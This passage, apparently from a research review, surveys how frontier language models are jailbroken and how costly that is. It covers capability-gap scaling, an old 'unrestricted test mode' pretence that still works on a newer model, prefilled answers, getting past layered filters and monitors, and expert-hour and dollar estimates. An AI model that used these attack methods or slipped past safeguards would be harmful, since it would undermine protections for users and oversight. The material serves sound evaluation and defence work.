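Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, a later version of the study of attacker-target pairs mentioned earlier, with over 600 pairs and 29 target models. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and had them attack the targets with PAIR, TAP and two other methods, with up to 25 attempts per request. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The highest success rate against each target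 fell as the target's score rose, with an R² of 0.83.

Their explanation is the gap in capability between attacker and target. If the attacker scores *a* and the target *t*, the gap is

δ = log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − log(*t* / (1 − *t*)),

and their typical curve for the success rate is

1 / (1 + e^(0.79 − 1.73δ)).

An attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The success rate falls to about 9% if the attacker scores 62% and the target 80%, and rises to about 68% if those scores are reversed.

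Several differences between the studies explain most of the apparent conflict:

- **The attackers.** People attacked the models in the competition, and they could learn from one another's successes and from feedback. In the other study, every attacker scored lower than the best closed targets.
- **The range of models.** Panfilov and colleagues included targets from a 1-billion-weight Llama model to OpenAI's o3. The institute compared leading models, and a correlation usually looks weaker over a narrower range.
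- **The models left out.** The R² of 0.83 excludes four early Llama models that were far more robust than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. They are good examples of the institute's point about effort.
- **The task.** The competition tested whether agents kept to their rules, often with instructions hidden in the material they read. A model that is better at following instructions might also be better at following those.

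Both findings can be true because a weak automated attacker does worse against more capable models, while a skilled person can still find weaknesses in a capable model with poor safeguards. The institute adds that a model's capability can sometimes help the attacker, for instance when the model can decode text that a weaker monitoring model can't.

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. The prediction assumes that a human attacker would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, but exam scores may be a poor measure of a person's skill at jailbreaking. In the same study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the test than with the scientific and technical ones. The competition shows little sign of the predicted decline so far. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but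 not correspondingly more robust.

### The same attack on a later model

Companies don't always fix a known jailbreak before their next release. In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a published jailbreak that dated from the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak relies on the pretence that the model is in a test mode without restrictions, and it worked unchanged on every request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

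The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The model had refused every direct request, so the old text must account for all the harmful answers. A test with only direct requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

This result covers one jailbreak and two models from the same company, so it doesn't show how long jailbreaks usually last. Results for other attacks have become outdated. We can infer little from the suffixes that worked on GPT-3.5 in 2023 about the models that have replaced it, and Claude 2 already resisted nearly all of them. But a newer model isn't always more robust than the one before. In the tests described earlier, a persuasion attack did better on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, though the test on 5.1 used a newer attacking model. Reports of a jailbreak's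 success rate need to include the date and exact model version, and an old jailbreak is worth retesting on every new release.

### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the studies that count optimisation steps use models with 0.5 to 20 billion weights, and many use fewer than 10 billion. Ehghaghi and colleagues list larger models and closed frontier models among the cases they left untested. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, and they often reason before answering and run behind filters.

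The computation required wouldn't be enough to protect such a model from a gradient search. Reaching 50% on the final version of Tulu 3 took 503.6 TFLOPs. If a model used a trillion weights for each token, 125 times as many as Tulu 3, the same number of steps would take roughly 63,000 TFLOPs. One data-centre chip at peak speed could do that in about a minute, although the model would need many chips to fit in memory. Even if the search took a hundred times as many steps, a well-funded attacker could afford it. The main obstacle is that the attacker doesn't have the weights, and the results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that suffixes from a small open-weight model are a poor substitute for a search on the target model itself.

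Large open-weight models don't have that protection, and simple attacks have worked on both large and small models. The old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and prefilled answers worked on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion weights. Neither attack required gradients.

The evidence on closed frontier models is stronger for the general conclusion that they can be jailbroken than for any particular estimate of the effort required. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, so size and capability have not made models immune. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests on four frontier models, reports that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed by more than a hundredfold under the same attacks. That gap is much larger than the one between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models,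 and it is between models that compete in the same market.

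## Deployed systems and the hours and dollars a jailbreak costs

Companies that sell access to a frontier model usually combine safety training with other defenses, which step counts for a bare model don't take into account. A filter may block a harmful request before it reaches the model. While the model is generating a response, another program may check its reasoning or activations for signs that it is about to comply, and a second filter may block the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also ban people who keep sending harmful requests and patch jailbreaks it discovers.

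In an invented example, a disguised request gets past the input filter 20% of the time, the model then complies 50% of the time, and the output filter misses 10% of harmful answers. If the three layers are independent, an attempt succeeds

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1%

of the time. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average, compared with two against the model alone. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, each account has only about a 10% chance of producing a success.

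The layers of a real defence are unlikely to be independent. A disguise that gets past one filter may also get past the next, or it may leave the model unable to give a useful answer. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning partly because the reasoning can reveal compliance even when the final answer is in a code that an output filter can't decode.

Someone planning a serious attack would also need answers to many questions, so a single lucky reply might not help much. Tests of commercial systems therefore often look for universal jailbreaks and measure how many hours of expert work or how many dollars it takes to find one.

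### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, its testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the testers had to develop a new attack.

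The institute links the progress in biology to new layers of protection, including real-time monitoring, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. But the comparison covers only two unnamed systems, so it doesn't measure how fast safeguards improve in general.

Expert time is also an imperfect measure of effort. As with the published DeepSeek jailbreak, the 10 minutes exclude the time spent on the original discovery. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the second one. It also cautions that a high compliance rate doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

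The institute found large differences in three further comparisons, for which it timed how long experts took to get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards:

- **Provider.** Two recent frontier models needed very different amounts of expert time for the same kind of request, biological misuse. Some systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks.
- **Type of request.** One model took much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other misuse. Besides adding protections for a particular subject, a company can block it more strictly if few people have legitimate reasons to ask about it.
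- **Access.** Open-weight models fell very quickly, in about the same time as poorly defended closed ones. Anyone running a copy can switch off the filters.

Protection varied even within a single subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A company could therefore report rapid progress or almost none, depending on which requests it chose to test.

Seven hours of work wouldn't stop a determined expert. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most advanced systems give governments and companies time to prepare before the capabilities that only those systems have today become cheap to reproduce, including in systems without good protection.

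### Paying for the search

At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, the two jailbreaks would have cost about $17 and $700 in labour. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, instead estimates what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit would pay in API fees, excluding wages.

The toolkit combines known techniques into candidate jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues tested the candidates in three rounds, separately for each model and each of five domains:

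1. Try the candidate on eight harmful requests, and keep it if at least four succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and keep it if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on the full set of 72 requests. It counts as universal if at least 54 succeed.

Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical questions that ask for information harmful in itself, so leaving out the motive wouldn't make them innocent. The scoring was much stricter than checking whether the model refused. An answer counted only if automated evaluators found that it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

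The researchers calculated cost in two ways. The simpler one divides the total spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one and confirm that it is reliable. In simplified form, it is

*c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (1 / *u*) × *d*.

Here *c* is the average price of a query, *s* is the share of candidates that pass a first screen of eight queries, and *u* is the share that are universal. Each candidate that passes gets another 95 queries, because it takes about 103 in total to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The last factor, *d*, raises the cost when successful jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, since the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

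Suppose a query costs 10 cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen, 2% are universal, and there are no near-copies, so *d* is 1. The attacker uses an average of 17.5 queries on each of 50 candidates, which costs $87.50. Giving every candidate the full 103 queries would cost $515. If near-copies raised *d* to 2, both costs would double.

| Model | Average spend per universal jailbreak | Cost of finding one, with a screen | Cost of finding one, without a screen |
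|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover four domains and leave out biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model.

FAR.AI's headline claim in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. For Gemini, this holds only for the average spend, because by the second method even its cheapest domain cost $307. FAR.AI also describes $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain tested, but in the full report a jailbreak needs to be universal in only one domain to count towards that average.

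The choice of method changes which domain looks weakest. For Grok, cyberattacks were the cheapest of the four domains by average spend, at $24, but the most expensive by the second method, at $206. This may be because the two methods treat near-copies and borderline jailbreaks differently.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the first screen from one query to 30, the typical cost ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper at every length, and both stayed well below the limit for the other two models.

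FAR.AI claims that jailbreak costs vary more than a hundredfold, based on a comparison of $58 with over $14,000, but the two figures come from different methods. Under the second method alone, $14,200 is about 140 times the cost for Grok's cheapest domain and about 70 times the cost for its most expensive. The true gap could be wider because $14,200 is a lower limit.

All these estimates leave out the cost of replacing closed accounts and the work of collecting 67 techniques, writing code to combine them and building evaluators to check the answers. But an attacker who can judge which techniques are likely to work may spend less than estimated, since the expert's candidates succeeded far more often than random ones. FAR.AI cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not its market price.

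An attacker can also choose which model to target. If several models could provide the same dangerous information, strong safeguards on one may only send the attacker to another. What matters then is how much time and money it takes to jailbreak the easiest capable model, which may be an open-weight one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Trying several services does take time, and each refusal gives a company another chance to notice the attempt.

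### What it means that two models held

The 1,500 random and expert candidates produced no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but hundreds for Grok and Gemini, so the attacks were strong enough to work on some models. Grok and Gemini also had one slight advantage, since they ran at a high reasoning level throughout, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, while Claude and GPT ran at a medium level in the first round. The previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either, so the result is less likely to be luck with one release.

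This is good evidence that recombining well-known techniques without adapting them to the target is a poor way to find a universal jailbreak for these two products, but much weaker evidence that no such jailbreak exists.

The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, and the sample covered only a small fraction of them. If none of 1,000 random candidates is universal, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.3%, but a share just under that would still mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

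The lower limit of $14,200 comes from the same kind of reasoning. It applies only to an attacker who searches in this way, and only if there is something to find. It is also the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is more robust.

The rule for success excludes partial jailbreaks that many attackers would find useful. One that worked on half of the requests would have almost no chance of succeeding on 54 of 72, so it would count as a failure. In Franco's tests, described earlier, attacks that adapt to the model's replies got harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 on about 5% of requests, which is compatible with finding no universal jailbreak.

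The evaluators could also have missed some universal jailbreaks. In a sample of 600 answers that people had labelled, the evaluators wrongly accepted only 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the real successes. If they missed that share for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. The error was probably smaller for the strongest jailbreaks, because the sample for Grok and Gemini deliberately included many answers that the evaluators had rejected. For Claude and GPT, the sample contained no real successes, so it can't show how often the evaluators would miss one.

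The test's biggest limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded any attack that adapts to the target, although they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, likewise says the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Timm and colleagues left out, for example, an automated attack on safety filters that UK AI Security Institute researchers published in February 2026, because each run needs a long search against the live system and so costs substantially more than a fixed prompt.

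The UK institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested by late 2025, and FAR.AI didn't, partly because the institute's experts could change tactics after a refusal and invent new attacks. They also tested earlier systems. Neither result shows how many hours a skilled team would need to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The chance of success in one attempt

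More recent figures measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports this rate for new models, using private test requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. An attempt can be one message or a conversation of several turns.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
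| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for a single attempt, but the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 attempts at a chemical request would succeed about half the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 95% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. Requests differ in difficulty, so the real rates would be lower, and a company might close the account long before the fiftieth attempt.

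All three models did slightly worse on biological requests, although biology is usually one of the most heavily defended subjects. The chemical and biological tests are separate benchmarks, so one may contain harder requests or better attacks.

Gray Swan's competition in November 2026 covered a wider range of models. Attackers broke GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest of the 24, in 0.3% of attempts (about one in 330) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest, in 11.4% (about one in nine). Success also depends on who is attacking. In a set of competition results for 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, but only 1,179 of those people, about a quarter, broke any model.

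Jailbreak success rates can differ greatly between single messages and whole conversations. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, tested 15 models in 2026 and found success rates of 2–65% for single messages and 8–88% for conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The rate was more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but it was lower for three Amazon models.

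A single setting can affect robustness as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's tests, the jailbreak success rate in conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. A customer who turns reasoning off to save money or time may be using a much less robust product than the one in a published test.

Access matters in these newer tests too. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports Scale AI's results on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the rules on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. Scale AI's tests used only chat messages, but Oathout and colleagues recommend also testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because that is how attackers use them.

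Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that accounts for the difference in access between closed and open-weight models. The company, which compares AI models, tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever protections those include. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, as an attacker could. A poor score for an open-weight model therefore applies to the downloadable copy, and the same model might score better when hosted behind good filters.

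The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. Models also score higher for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get the best score. FAR.AI's dollar estimates don't measure whether a model still answers harmless requests. A company could make a jailbreak very expensive by blocking all questions about chemistry, but the model would then be less useful to students and chemists.

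The index gives refusals more weight than helpful answers, and its first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It measures how well refusals hold up against a fixed set of techniques and doesn't estimate how long an attacker would need to find a better one.

### Patches, reports and severity

Any of these costs can change when a company updates its safeguards, though an update may fix only part of the problem. The candidates chosen by FAR.AI's expert included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number stayed about the same or rose.

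In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways for outsiders to report a jailbreak. Both pay rewards for some jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Even an established group such as FAR.AI gets uneven results, according to Gleave. Companies listen to its reports, but they dispute how serious the problem is, set their own timetable and don't guarantee that they will act.

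It is hard to settle disputes over how serious a jailbreak is without a common scale. Anthropic published an early draft of one when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and had been developing it with partners in its Glasswing cybersecurity project. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. The system scores a jailbreak on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

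The proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first. Most of the numbers in jailbreak research relate to only one or two of the three factors. A success rate across many requests measures scope. Queries, hours and dollars measure effort, but often the effort to find a jailbreak rather than to use it. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to develop could still be very easy to use if it is a short text that anyone can paste.

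Capability gain is the hardest of the three to measure. FAR.AI's evaluators checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. A single poem that gets a vague paragraph from a chatbot would rate high for ease of use and low for capability gain. A jailbreak that needs special software but reliably produces working attack code might need patching more urgently, even though it takes many more steps.
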